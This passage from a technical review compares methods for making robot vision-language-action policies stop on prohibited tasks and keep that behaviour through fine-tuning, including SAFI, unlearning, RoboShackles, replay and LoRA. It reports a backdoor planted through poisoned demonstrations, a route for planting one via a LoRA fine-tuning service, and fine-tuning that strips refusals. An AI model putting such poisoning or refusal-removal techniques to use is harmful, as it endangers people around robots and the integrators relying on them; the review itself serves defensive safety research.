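| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

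SAFI is the only method here that nearly always stopped the task, avoided recorded incidents and kept most of the permitted skills. But its advantage over refusal fine-tuning is less general than the averages suggest. Almost all of the prohibited completions under refusal fine-tuning came from one task, turning on the stove, which the robot did in 97.5% of early takeovers and all mid-task takeovers. On the four Spatial tasks, the robot never completed the prohibited task after refusal fine-tuning, but did so in 3.4% of trials with SAFI.

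A gap in the training data probably explains the stove result. To create refusal examples for that task, Liu and colleagues interrupted the demonstrations before the gripper touched the stove, so the policy had no examples of backing out after contact. The comparison therefore doesn't show that returning home is inherently worse than holding still. But with the wine bottle, 65% of mid-task takeovers led to a physical incident when the robot returned home, compared with none for SAFI. Returning home also reduced skill more than SAFI did on the Object tasks, where success on permitted tasks fell from 94.2% to 77.2%.

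SAFI's learned hold is less steady than the scripted one. In one Spatial task, a bowl sits between a plate and a ramekin, and the robot must not move it onto the plate. After a mid-task takeover, the SAFI policy still did so in 27.5% of trials, and in 37.5% when Liu and colleagues doubled the observation period from 220 to 440 actions. The scripted hold never moved the bowl onto the plate in either period, so the failures come from what the policy learned, not from holding as a response to this task.

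The longer test also shows how much the incident count depends on its definition. At the end, the gripper was touching the bowl in only 32.5% of trials. Even if every completed trial ended with the gripper empty, the robot had lost contact with the bowl without completing the task in at least 30% of trials. None of these trials counted as an incident, because an object counts as dropped only if it falls more than 10 centimetres and misses its intended destination. A rate of 0.0% is therefore reassuring about long falls, but it doesn't rule out slips of a few centimetres, which could damage fragile objects. The definition can also count normal operation as an incident. In the Object tasks, every incident recorded for the original policy came from a successful trial that ended with the item touching the basket, which suggests an ordinary release.

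### Removing a behaviour without supplying another

Five of the methods in the table come from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data without training the network again from scratch. An integrator might consider unlearning for a hazardous skill that a base policy already has. The simplest version is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training on the prohibited demonstrations:

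$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,A)\sim\mathcal{D}_p}\,\ell\big(\hat{A}_\theta(x), A\big)$$

This loss is small when the error on the demonstrated action is large. The formula doesn't specify what the robot should do instead, and a more extreme command generally produces a larger error. That would explain the saturated commands in every trial. It would also explain why the held object in the Spatial and Object tasks ended up an average of 64 centimetres from its position at takeover, compared with 3 centimetres under SAFI.

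Gradient difference adds training on permitted tasks. This recovers some skill, but the commands on the prohibited task remain extreme. NPO-RT adapts negative preference optimization, which treats the prohibited demonstration as a rejected answer. It also trains on permitted tasks. RMU pushes the network's internal activations on the prohibited task towards a random vector, while keeping those on permitted tasks close to the originals.

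NPO-RT shows why the takeover test matters. From the normal starting position, its policies completed the prohibited task in at most 4.4% of trials in any group, and they lost little or no skill at permitted tasks. After takeover, the same policies completed it in 17.3% to 45.4% of trials, depending on the group.

Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, developed a more selective method for VLA policies. They use three sets of data: behaviour to remove, behaviour to keep, and near neighbours of the unwanted behaviour that should survive. They score the network's layers by how strongly each affects forgetting relative to retention, and attach LoRA matrices to the best candidates. Training then edits the visual encoder, the projector (the part that passes visual information to the language model) and the upper language layers in turn. In simplified notation, training tries to make this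 sum small:

$$J(\theta) = K(\theta) + a\,V(\theta) - b\,E(\theta) - c\,D(\theta)$$

$K$ is low when the policy keeps its wanted actions, and $V$ is low when it keeps the internal visual features behind them. $E$ is the error on the unwanted behaviour, and $D$ measures how far the policy's outputs on that behaviour have moved from the original policy's. The loss subtracts $E$ and $D$, so training increases them. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight the terms.

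Ranjan and Polyzou report a 78% task success rate and a 5% safety violation rate on recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data. The violation rate is how often disallowed behaviour occurs under prompts meant to trigger it. Gradient ascent gave the same violation rate but only 40% task success. Removing the terms that protect wanted behaviour lowered violations slightly, to 4%, but also lowered task success to 64%. The main results don't include the unedited policy for comparison, so they don't show how many violations the editing removed.

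Editing the language layers alone left violations at 8%, compared with 12% for the visual encoder alone and 15% for the projector alone. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, subtracting a skill from a policy's vision-language backbone suppressed it as completely as subtracting it from the whole network, while editing only the action head left the skill's success rate at 80%. SAFI trains the language layers as well as the action head, which fits these results, although both come from removing behaviour rather than teaching a robot to hold still.

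Ranjan and Polyzou also tested the edited weights after compression, which integrators often use to fit a policy onto a robot's computer. At 4-bit precision, violations rose from 5% to 8% for VLA-Forget and from 5% to 16% for gradient ascent. Compression therefore brought back some of the unwanted behaviour without any new training. Ordinary fine-tuning may well bring back more. The SAFI experiments did not test the effect of either one.

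VLA-Forget did much worse than SAFI in Liu and colleagues' takeover test. But they had to adapt VLA-Forget to OpenVLA-OFT, and their saved version produced different actions after reloading. The figures in the table are for that adaptation, so they are weak evidence against the original method.

Liu and colleagues also tried SAFI on a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants through poisoned training data. When a particular box is in view, the compromised policy puts it in a location that the attacker chose. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of takeovers before editing and in none after SAFI. Gradient ascent also stopped the attack every time, but physical incidents occurred in 40% of trials and commands saturated in all of them. RMU matched SAFI on all three measures. Poisoned and clean demonstrations can share an instruction, so the policy has to use visual input to tell them apart. After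 SAFI, the policy's success rate on clean tasks was 96.0%, compared with 91.0% before. These results are better evidence of selective stopping than the main experiments, though they cover only two tasks and one visual trigger.

### What each part of the training does

Liu and colleagues removed each half of the SAFI loss in turn. Without the fallback examples, the robot still completed the prohibited task in 99.7% of Spatial takeovers and 100% of Object takeovers. When they removed the permitted demonstrations instead, the robot held still regardless of the instruction, and its success rate on permitted tasks fell to zero.

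With both halves, permitted success fell from 99.2% to 96.9% on Spatial and from 94.2% to 93.1% on Object. Each figure comes from 360 trials, so chance could easily explain the one-point drop on Object. It may be fairer to compare these results with those of the policies that received the same further training without fallback examples, which reached 98.3% on Spatial and 96.7% on Object. By that comparison, learning to hold lowered permitted success by about one and a half points on Spatial and three and a half on Object.

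Where in the task the holding examples came from mattered more than how many there were. Liu and colleagues trained one variant only on holding examples from before the gripper first closed. Its policies never completed the prohibited task from the start, but after takeover they completed it in 100% of Spatial trials and 98.7% of Object trials. With the same number of examples drawn from the whole task, the rate after takeover was 0.6% in both groups. If an integrator writes refusals only for the start of a task, the policy is therefore likely to carry on once it is past that point, for example when a person steps into the scene after the robot has picked something up.

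Training too briefly also gives poor results. After 100 updates, SAFI suppressed only 24.7% of Spatial takeovers, and permitted success was 85.0%. By 300 updates, the figures were 99.7% and 97.2%. Liu and colleagues chose among saved versions of each policy by testing both measures on separate starting states. This requires a simulator or a robot that can safely attempt the prohibited task. They used one training seed and no physical robot. Repeating the SAFI runs with more seeds would be especially useful because the arm's steadiness varied greatly between seeds in the no-action experiments by Jang and colleagues.

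### RoboShackles and generated hazards

SAFI needs demonstrations of the behaviour it suppresses, but recording a robot stabbing someone's hand would be unethical, so Yin and colleagues generate such demonstrations. They start with ordinary recordings from DROID, a public collection of robot data. A vision-language model describes the scene and writes an instruction for an image editor. The edit might replace a mug with a knife, and the place where the robot would put the mug with an open human hand. A video generator then produces a clip of the harmful outcome, and human reviewers discard implausible results.

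The RoboShackles training set contains 6,000 safe recordings and 6,000 hazardous clips. The hazards are injury to a hand, injury to a whole person, fire, electric shock, overflowing water and falling objects. Safe clips keep their original actions. Hazardous clips keep the harmful instruction, but their target action is zero motion in all seven dimensions, including the gripper. These zeros are set before the values are rescaled. Unlike SAFI's target, this one does not depend on whether the gripper was open or closed.

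Yin and colleagues fine-tuned World Guidance (WoG), a policy that predicts compact features of the future scene and uses them to choose its actions. They froze its vision encoder and trained the language and action modules. Besides the imitation loss, they added a term for the predicted future:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \cos(O^c, f), & \text{safe clip} \\ \max\big(0,\; \cos(O^c, f) - 0.2\big), & \text{hazardous clip} \end{cases}$$

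$O^c$ represents what happens next in the clip, $f$ is the policy's internal prediction, and the cosine measures their similarity, with 1 meaning they point the same way. The term pulls the prediction towards the real future on safe clips and, on hazardous ones, pushes it away from the harmful future until the similarity drops to 0.2. The policy learns from what the harm would look like as well as from the command to stay still.

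This training reduced the share of 1,200 held-out hazardous clips in which WoG produced unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%. After training, the rate ranged from 0.5% for hazards involving hands to 18.0% for falling objects. Hazards that arise from an innocent-looking instruction seem to be harder for the model overall, although electrical and water hazards had the same 8.5% rate as threats to a whole person.

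For these figures, Yin and colleagues gave each policy only the first frame of each clip and examined the chunk of actions it proposed, without running a robot or a simulator. They counted a response as unsafe if any of the first six action values reached 0.01 at any step, so even an arm backing away from the hand would count as unsafe. They ignored the gripper command. Ten of the thirteen policies they tested had an unsafe rate of 100%. A policy that starts moving whatever the instruction would get the same result, so this does not show that all ten would have caused an injury.

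An offline test also can't show whether near-zero commands keep the arm still for long. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, small residual motions added up over 300 steps. In one of their three trained copies, the arm's largest displacement had a median of 4.8 to 8.1 centimetres, depending on the input. The RoboShackles test doesn't include a takeover either, because every trial stops at the first frame.

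All 1,200 test clips are hazardous, so a policy that never moved would score a perfect 0%. To check for this, Yin and colleagues separately measured success on permitted tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark. After fine-tuning, average success fell from 73.7% to 64.1% on one set of tasks for a Google robot, from 54.9% to 52.7% on the same tasks with altered scenes, and from 46.9% to 43.8% on tasks for another arm, the WidowX. The Google average combines large changes in both directions. Success at picking up a drinks can dropped from 92.7% to 74.7%, while success with drawers rose from 50.9% to 63.0%.

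The size of this loss is uncertain. The text of the paper's supplement gives averages that differ from those in its tables, including a rise to 49.0% on the WidowX. Yin and colleagues also don't report results for a copy of WoG fine-tuned only on the 6,000 safe clips, so some or all of the loss may come from training on DROID rather than from learning to stay still.

The more serious gap is that no test pairs a hazardous edited scene with a harmless edited one. The hazardous training scenes had been through an image editor, but the safe recordings had not. The policy could have learned to freeze at traces of editing and still do well on test clips made the same way. The simulated tasks cannot rule this out because they contain no edited images. A version of HazardArena's twins would help, such as a pair of images in which the same mug is edited into a wooden spoon in one and a knife in the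 other. Yin and colleagues also compared six values of the similarity margin on the same 1,200 clips and used the best one, 0.2, which makes 9.67% slightly optimistic. They repeated the evaluation with three random seeds and got identical decisions, but all three runs tested the same trained policy.

### When holding still is the wrong response

In most RoboShackles scenes, doing nothing is safe at the moment of the test. The prompts for the image editor specify that the burner is off and the tap is not running, so a robot that stays still prevents the fire or the flood. If the tap were already on and the sink nearly full, staying still would let the sink overflow. A glass at the edge of a table may also fall if nobody moves it, and the falling-object scenes train the policy to leave it there.

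Holding still can be just as unsuitable once the robot has begun to act. If the arm is pressing someone's hand against a table, a command for zero motion may keep the pressure on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may need to make a controlled movement if an object is unstable or physical contact has already begun. Their initial check excludes tasks where holding still fails in simulation, but it covers only the states they try and the incidents they define, so it would not reveal that a robot holding a hot pan above a child should move it away.

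Holding still can come too late to prevent harm. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for hazards before, during and after a manipulation, includes tasks where the danger comes from the state the robot leaves objects in. After the robot completes such a task, the simulation runs for five more seconds with the robot motionless, because an object that seems to be in place may not yet be stable. Holding still does not prevent a badly placed jar from toppling during that time.

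SAFI's loss could use targets other than holding still, such as lowering an object to the table or withdrawing from contact, and Liu and colleagues suggest both as future work. Yin and colleagues plan to collect motions that resolve a hazard. These demonstrations would be harder to produce than examples of holding still, because the command to hold still is the same in every state, while a safe way to put down a knife depends on what is beneath it and who is nearby. A policy with several such responses would also have to choose the right one for the situation, and neither project has tested whether one can.

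## Replaying the base policy's behaviour during fine-tuning

SAFI and RoboShackles add a behaviour that the starting policy lacked. An integrator whose base policy already behaves well needs instead to keep that behaviour while teaching the robot something else. Replay fills part of each training batch with earlier data, so the old behaviour still counts towards the loss. The replay experiments measured retained skills, or retained knowledge where the extra data were questions about images, but none measured safety behaviour.

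### What replay adds to the loss

If a fraction $r$ of the training examples comes from earlier data, the loss is on average

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = (1-r)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

where both terms are the ordinary imitation loss. When $r$ is zero, the policy can lose an old skill without any rise in the loss. With replay, an update that makes the old actions less likely raises the second term, and later updates tend to correct it. Liu and colleagues relied on this effect in SAFI when they mixed in demonstrations of permitted tasks.

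Old tasks share the replayed fraction, so each one appears less often as their number grows. Suppose a policy is learning its tenth task in batches of eight examples, four from the new task and four from the nine old ones. Each old task then supplies an average of $4/9$ of an example per batch, about 5.6% of the training data. Over 10,000 updates, the policy trains on roughly 4,400 examples from each old task. If the integrator stored 1,000 examples per task, each is repeated four or five times, but if the integrator stored only ten, each is repeated more than 400 times and the policy may memorise them.

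*RECALL* (2026) compares fine-tuning with and without the old demonstrations. Success on previously mastered tasks collapsed when training used only newly collected recoveries, in which the robot gets out of a failure. When the training data also included the old demonstrations, one policy succeeded in 95.6% of trials on the previously mastered tasks and 49.2% on the tasks the new data covered.

### Letting the base policy supply the old data

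An integrator often cannot replay the base policy's training data, because the developer has not released it. Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, replace the missing data with recordings of the base policy at work. They freeze a copy of the policy, put it in control of the integrator's robot and give it an instruction of a kind it probably met in training. The policy proposes a chunk of 50 actions, the robot executes the first 25, and the policy then proposes another chunk from the new camera images. The recorded images and proposed actions become training examples, called self-demonstrations. The combined loss is

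$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o,\;\hat{a}\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid o)}\big[\ell(o,\hat{a};\theta)\big]$$

The first term covers the integrator's own demonstrations. In the second, $o$ is a recorded observation, which includes the instruction, $\hat{a}$ is the chunk that the base policy proposed for it, and $\ell$ is the training loss for that pair. The constant $\lambda$ weights the second term. The best results came from drawing half of the training examples from each source.

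The target $\hat{a}$ is whatever the base policy did, whether or not it worked. Self-demonstrations therefore preserve behaviour, including mistakes.

Garg and colleagues tested this in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. The policy, π0.5, could do none of the simulated tasks at first, so they trained it on ten, such as opening a microwave and placing a cup, until it succeeded in 90.8% of trials. They treated the result as the base policy and its training data as unavailable. Then they fine-tuned it on two new block-stacking tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. For replay, they used ten self-demonstrations per old task, including failures.

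| Data used in fine-tuning | Ten old tasks | Two new tasks | Stacking unfamiliar shapes | New combinations of the stacking skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations only | 16.6% | 93.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| New demonstrations and self-demonstrations | 70.6% | 98.0% | 44.5% | 14.0% |
| New demonstrations and stored original data | 85.6% | 97.0% | 30.0% | 15.3% |

Fine-tuning on the new demonstrations alone reduced success on six of the ten old tasks to zero. Replaying self-demonstrations, which are recordings of the base policy's own behaviour, prevented most of this loss without reducing success on the new tasks. But the policy became worse at applying the new skill to unfamiliar objects, such as a cylinder or a sphere. Replaying stored original data preserved more of the old skills but reduced this generalisation further, so the reduction seems to come from replay in general and not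 from imperfections in the self-demonstrations.

The benefit was smaller when Garg and colleagues moved the main camera to point straight down. This change lowered the base policy's success on the old tasks to 51.6% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on new demonstrations alone reduced it further to 21.4%, compared with 36.0% when they added self-demonstrations recorded from the new camera position. Replay apparently did harm in the cup task, where the base policy succeeded in 24% of trials from the new viewpoint. Fine-tuning on stacking alone raised that to 46%, but adding self-demonstrations returned it to 24%. Each of these three figures comes from 50 trials, so chance may account for some of the difference, but a policy trained to copy one that performs poorly could easily perform poorly too.

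### Results on a physical robot

The physical experiments are closer to an integrator's situation because Garg and colleagues started with the released π0.5, which reached for the right object in 70% to 80% of trials on their two-armed ALOHA robot but never grasped one. They recorded 30 human demonstrations of picking up a red or green cube, totalling 2.2 minutes. They also added 15 self-demonstrations of attempts to put objects into containers, none with a successful grasp.

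After fine-tuning on the human demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in none of 20 pick-and-place trials. With self-demonstrations added, it succeeded in 55%. It had apparently learned to grasp from the human demonstrations and kept the placing movement from its own failed attempts. Success at picking up the cubes rose from 65% to 90%, although with 20 trials per figure this gain could be due to chance. When human demonstrations of every task replaced the self-demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 65% of pick-and-place trials and 95% of cube trials.

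Self-demonstrations also preserved movements that neither dataset contained. Garg and colleagues asked the robot to push objects and to pour from or turn over containers, and six people rated videos without knowing which policy they were watching. The robot attempted the requested push in 82% of rated trials with self-demonstrations, compared with 38% when all the data came from people. For pouring and turning, the figures were 94% and 43%. This is encouraging for safety dispositions, because an integrator can't record every situation in which a robot should hold back. But these tests measured movements, so they don't establish that a tendency not to move would survive as well.

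When the new task was fitting gears onto pegs, self-demonstrations raised success from 40% to 90% in ten trials, but the robot then picked up ordinary objects in only 20% of trials, compared with 85% with gear demonstrations alone. Garg and colleagues suspect this is because the policy had practised grasping small objects only through failed attempts. Training also required more than 120 GB of graphics memory, and someone had to choose the instructions and review the recordings. In a control experiment with poorly filtered recordings, the policy did worse than with human demonstrations alone.

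The robot sometimes picked up an object again after placing it correctly. Neither the human demonstrations nor the self-demonstrations showed the scene after a successful placement, so the policy had no examples of when to stop. Garg and colleagues removed recordings with unsafe contact, such as a gripper wedged against the rim of a basket, but they did not count unsafe contacts after fine-tuning. The experiment therefore can't show whether removing those recordings made the robot safer.

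### Why another study found little forgetting

The fall from 90.8% to 16.6% seems to conflict with the title of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. That study trained two pretrained policies, π0 and GR00T N1.5, on groups of ten LIBERO tasks, one task after another. It stored 10, 100 or 1,000 time steps from each task's demonstrations (about 0.2%, 2% or 20% of the data) and drew half of the later training examples from them. It measured forgetting as negative backward transfer, the average drop in success on earlier tasks.

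The table averages the results for the Spatial, Object and Goal groups. BC-Transformer is a small policy without robot pretraining.

| Time steps stored per task | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Only the largest store almost eliminated forgetting in the pretrained policies. With 2% of the data, average forgetting was 0.12 and 0.18, although the study's introduction describes zero forgetting as common at that size. On LIBERO-10, a fourth group with longer and more varied tasks, the averages were 0.23 and 0.53.

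Without replay, the pretrained policies did not resist forgetting. Negative backward transfer on the Object tasks was 0.70 for π0 and 0.75 for GR00T. Garg and colleagues' simulated policy lost 0.74 in the same units when they fine-tuned it on new demonstrations alone, but only 0.05 when they replayed about 20% of the original data. The two studies therefore agree closely when the conditions match. The earlier study found that pretrained policies need some replay, but only a little.

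The studies also trained different weights. Garg and colleagues updated all of them, while the earlier study used LoRA for much of π0 and kept GR00T's backbone fixed. These restrictions can't be the main reason for the earlier study's low forgetting, because both policies forgot heavily under the same restrictions without replay. Penalizing changes to weights that had mattered for earlier tasks also barely helped, with forgetting still at 0.61 for π0 and 0.77 for GR00T.

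Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how similar the tasks are to one another. All ten Spatial tasks involve putting a black bowl on a plate, so learning one gives practice at the others, whereas stacking blocks gives little practice at opening a microwave. If an integrator's new task is unlike the base policy's old ones, the results will probably be closer to those of Garg and colleagues.

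Skills that seemed lost often came back quickly. In the study, π0 regained its best success rate on a forgotten task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps when retrained with the full original data. A hazardous skill may return as easily, much as drawer-opening did in the policy that Wang and colleagues edited.

### When an old instruction triggers a new task

A policy with too little replay can fail misleadingly by carrying out the wrong task competently. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a policy to put a bowl on a stove and then to put it on a cabinet, with 100 stored frames from the first task. When they then asked for the bowl on the stove, one copy of the policy put it on the cabinet in 47 of 50 trials and another did so in 49 of 50. They call this instruction takeover. It would be worse than fumbling if the old response to the instruction had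 been a refusal.

Doubling the number of replayed examples per update did not prevent it. Repeating the same frames adds no information about what the policy should do in other situations. Two policies have the same expected loss if they differ only in how they respond to the old instruction on observations that never appear with it in training. Training might still generalise to those situations, but the replay data cannot directly correct an error there. The measurements are consistent with this explanation: the policy's outputs shifted 22 times as much on frames left out of the store as on stored frames in one training run, and 68 times as much in another.

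The proposed remedy, cross-instruction anchoring, pairs images from the new task with old instructions and trains the policy to respond as its frozen predecessor would:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XIA}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(\pi_\theta(o_{\text{new}},\ell_{\text{old}}),\;\pi_{\text{prev}}(o_{\text{new}},\ell_{\text{old}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between the two policies' outputs, and $\alpha$, set to 1 in the experiments, weights that term. The method needs no further demonstrations of the old tasks, and *Beyond Expert Replay* reports higher success and less forgetting than ordinary replay with the same store. As with self-demonstrations, training copies the old policy's response even when it is wrong.

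Garg and colleagues tried a related shortcut on the ALOHA robot. They showed the base policy images from human demonstrations and trained on the actions it proposed, without letting it move the robot. The resulting policy never succeeded. The images may have been too unfamiliar for a base policy that could not yet grasp on that robot. The frozen predecessor in cross-instruction anchoring, by contrast, had already learned its tasks on the same robot. An integrator adapting a policy to new hardware may therefore have to run it on the robot to get usable replay data.

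### Co-training on questions about images

Another kind of replay protects the backbone's knowledge. During fine-tuning, the integrator mixes in questions about images with written answers, similar to those used to train the backbone before it saw any robot data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, give the loss, in slightly different notation, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{robot}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid v,\ell)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{questions}}}\big[\log V_\theta(\ell' \mid v,\ell)\big]$$

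where $v$ is an image and $\ell$ the accompanying text. The first term trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to produce the demonstrated action $a$. The second trains the backbone $V_\theta$ to produce the written answer $\ell'$. An integrator has to collect and store the questions, spend computing time on them, and find a workable ratio of questions to robot data by trial and error. Xu and colleagues consider this cost prohibitive for end users and propose a different policy design that avoids it.

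*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko et al., 2026) tests whether policies can still act on what they know. Its benchmark, Act2Answer, puts two pictures on a simulated table and asks the robot to place a cube on the correct one, such as the picture of a sheep. It has 1,720 questions in 12 categories, and the robot faces each question twice, with the pictures swapped, because some policies favour one side. Guessing gives 50%, and in most categories a score must differ from that by about six points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

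Kachaev and colleagues compared three policies whose training had included image questions with three trained mainly or only on robot data. The co-trained policies did better on average, but most of the advantage came from one of them, Magma. Averaged over the 12 categories, Magma scored 72%, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 scored 62%, and InternVLA-M1 scored 56%, the same as SpatialVLA, which was not co-trained. Swapping the layout showed that InternVLA-M1 was mostly choosing a side on traffic signs, where it scored 87% in one layout and 20% in the other.

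These policies also differ in architecture, size and robot data, so the comparison can't show that co-training caused the advantage. Testing that would require training the same policy with and without the questions. It is also unclear how much ability some of the weaker policies had to lose. PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind π0, scored close to 50% in every category when it answered in text, including colours, although π0 identified colours in 86% of trials. π0's low scores in other categories are therefore weak evidence of what robot training removed.

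After Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA further on a small set of pick-and-place demonstrations, several of its scores fell, including those for colours (from 89% to 82%) and telling the time (from 49% to 37%). A policy that guessed between the two pictures would be right about half the time, so ignorance alone cannot explain a score of 37%. The robot may sometimes have put the cube on neither picture, so part of the decline may reflect worse control or instruction following rather than lost knowledge.

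Knowledge that survives in the backbone may still not affect the robot's movements. Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from each layer's internal activations. The middle layers often contained the answer, but the signal weakened towards the layers that produce actions. None of the questions were about whether the robot should carry out an instruction. The nearest category was traffic signs, but putting a cube on the right sign only shows that the policy recognises the sign and doesn't test whether it would obey it.

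### Replaying refusals and stops

An integrator could in principle replay a base policy's refusals as well as its skills, by giving it hazardous instructions, recording how it declines and mixing the recordings into the task data. No published study appears to have tested this. Unlike HazardArena's newly written refusals, the recordings copy whatever the base policy does, so the method can work only if the policy already declines reliably. If it declined in 70 of 100 hazardous trials, the unfiltered recordings would also include 30 attempts at the hazard, and fine-tuning would train the policy to imitate those too. Many current policies, including the six that Jang and colleagues tested, would probably provide few usable recordings.

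The recordings would also need a different filter. Garg and colleagues discard any recording in which the robot never approaches the named object, which is sensible for skills but would remove every refusal in which the arm stays still. The SAFI experiments suggest that some recordings would also have to begin partway through a task, in simulation or with harmless props in case the base policy continued the task.

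If half the training data were split equally among ten old behaviours, and refusals were one of them, refusals would make up 5% of the examples, about a tenth of their share in HazardArena.

Cross-instruction anchoring might avoid the need to stage hazards. An integrator could pair a dangerous instruction, such as "put the fork in the power outlet", with ordinary images from the new task and train the policy to respond as the base policy does. This could help when the wording alone makes the danger clear. It would not cover an instruction to turn on a tap when the sink is already full, unless the new task's images included a full sink.

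## Low-rank adaptation (LoRA): small updates and what they preserve

Replay protects old behaviour through the training data, whereas LoRA limits how fine-tuning can change the weights. Integrators choose LoRA mainly because it needs fewer computing resources, but many also expect it to reduce forgetting, since the original weights stay fixed. The main robot experiment testing this measured retained knowledge, while the experiments on whether LoRA erodes an existing safety disposition used language models and a vision-language model, with no robot.

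### The update and its rank

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, $W$. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and learns an addition to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The integrator chooses $r$, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. The matrix $A$ reduces an input $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns them into a change in the layer's output. The rank of $BA$, which is the number of independent directions this change can take, is therefore at most $r$.

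Full fine-tuning of a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns trains all 16,777,216 weights. LoRA at rank 16 trains $16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$ numbers, or 0.8% as many. At rank 256 it trains 2,097,152, or 12.5%.

A low rank is often enough to learn a new robot task. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a LoRA variant that chooses the rank separately for each layer and input and that matched or beat full fine-tuning on four real-robot tasks. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that LoRA also matched full fine-tuning for π0 in industrial manipulation. It recommends rank 16 to 32 for the language model and action expert, but full training for the vision encoder, because adapting to images of a new workspace requires a higher-rank change. A policy tuned this way may still be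 called "LoRA-tuned", even though nothing limits the rank of the changes to the vision encoder, which the policy uses to detect hazards.

### How a low-rank update can remove a refusal

At rank 1, the update adds $b\,(a \cdot x)$ to the layer's output, where $a$ and $b$ are single vectors. Suppose $a \cdot x$ is 4 when the instruction is dangerous and 0 otherwise, and $b$ points away from the direction that makes later layers hold the arm still. The update then strongly weakens the refusal and has no effect on permitted tasks. It requires only 8,192 trained numbers in the layer described above. Nothing in training on permitted tasks favors exactly this update, but dangerous and permitted instructions share many features, so an update that helps the robot finish permitted tasks can easily change how it responds to dangerous ones.

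The rank also does not limit the size of the update. Multiplying $B$ by ten makes the change ten times larger and leaves its rank the same. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA changed language models' weights more than full fine-tuning did, but disturbed their internal activations less on harmless inputs. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA could teach refusals about as well as training the whole model.

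LoRA can remove refusals about as effectively as full fine-tuning. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the chat model Llama 2 7B at rank 8, changing only two kinds of matrix in its attention layers. Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with no harmful examples added, raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 3.03% to 86.67%. That share was measured only by checking for refusal phrases, and many of the answers were fairly mild, with an average harmfulness of 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on 100 deliberately harmful examples instead gave an average of 4.66 with LoRA and 4.71 with full fine-tuning, so the low rank gave almost no protection.

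Robot policies can also learn harmful behaviour through LoRA. Three of the four policies in HazardArena became more hazardous under LoRA as their skills improved. Li and colleagues describe how an attacker without access to the full set of weights can plant a backdoor by submitting poisoned demonstrations to a LoRA fine-tuning service.

### VLM2VLA: robot actions written as text

Motor commands look very different from the web text that a backbone learned from. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch often leads developers to fine-tune every weight, which overwrites the backbone's knowledge. Its method, VLM2VLA, rewrites the commands as ordinary text so that LoRA is enough to train the policy.

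They started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters that Google trained to follow instructions. The resulting policy writes a subtask, then a rough motion plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and then a chunk of movements:

$$p(a, m, l \mid o, L) = p(l \mid o, L)\; p(m \mid l, o)\; p(a \mid m, l, o)$$

Here $L$ is the instruction, $o$ the camera image, $l$ the subtask, $m$ the motion plan and $a$ the chunk. Each movement is a short list of numbers. For example, "0.007, -0.002, -0.045, 1.0" moves the gripper 0.7 centimetres forward, 0.2 to the right and 4.5 down, and keeps it open.

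Hancock and colleagues made the training data by having Google's Gemini divide existing robot recordings into subtasks and describe the motion in each, which cost about $900. They also merged small movements into larger ones, because the policy otherwise tended to predict movements too small to be useful. They then trained LoRA matrices at rank 16 in one pass through the data.

The table gives scores on five of their twelve question-answering benchmarks: MMMU (general subject knowledge), TextVQA (reading text in photographs), DocVQA (reading documents), AI2D (science diagrams) and RealWorldQA (everyday scenes).

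| Model | MMMU | TextVQA | DocVQA | AI2D | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-IT, before robot training | 46.0 | 68.9 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| VLM2VLA | 42.7 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 43.3 |
| VLM2VLA with rare tokens for digits | 45.9 | 64.2 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 44.5 |
| Prismatic, OpenVLA's backbone before robot training | 35.0 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 54.6 | 30.8 |
| OpenVLA | 26.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
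| π0.5 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 2.7 |

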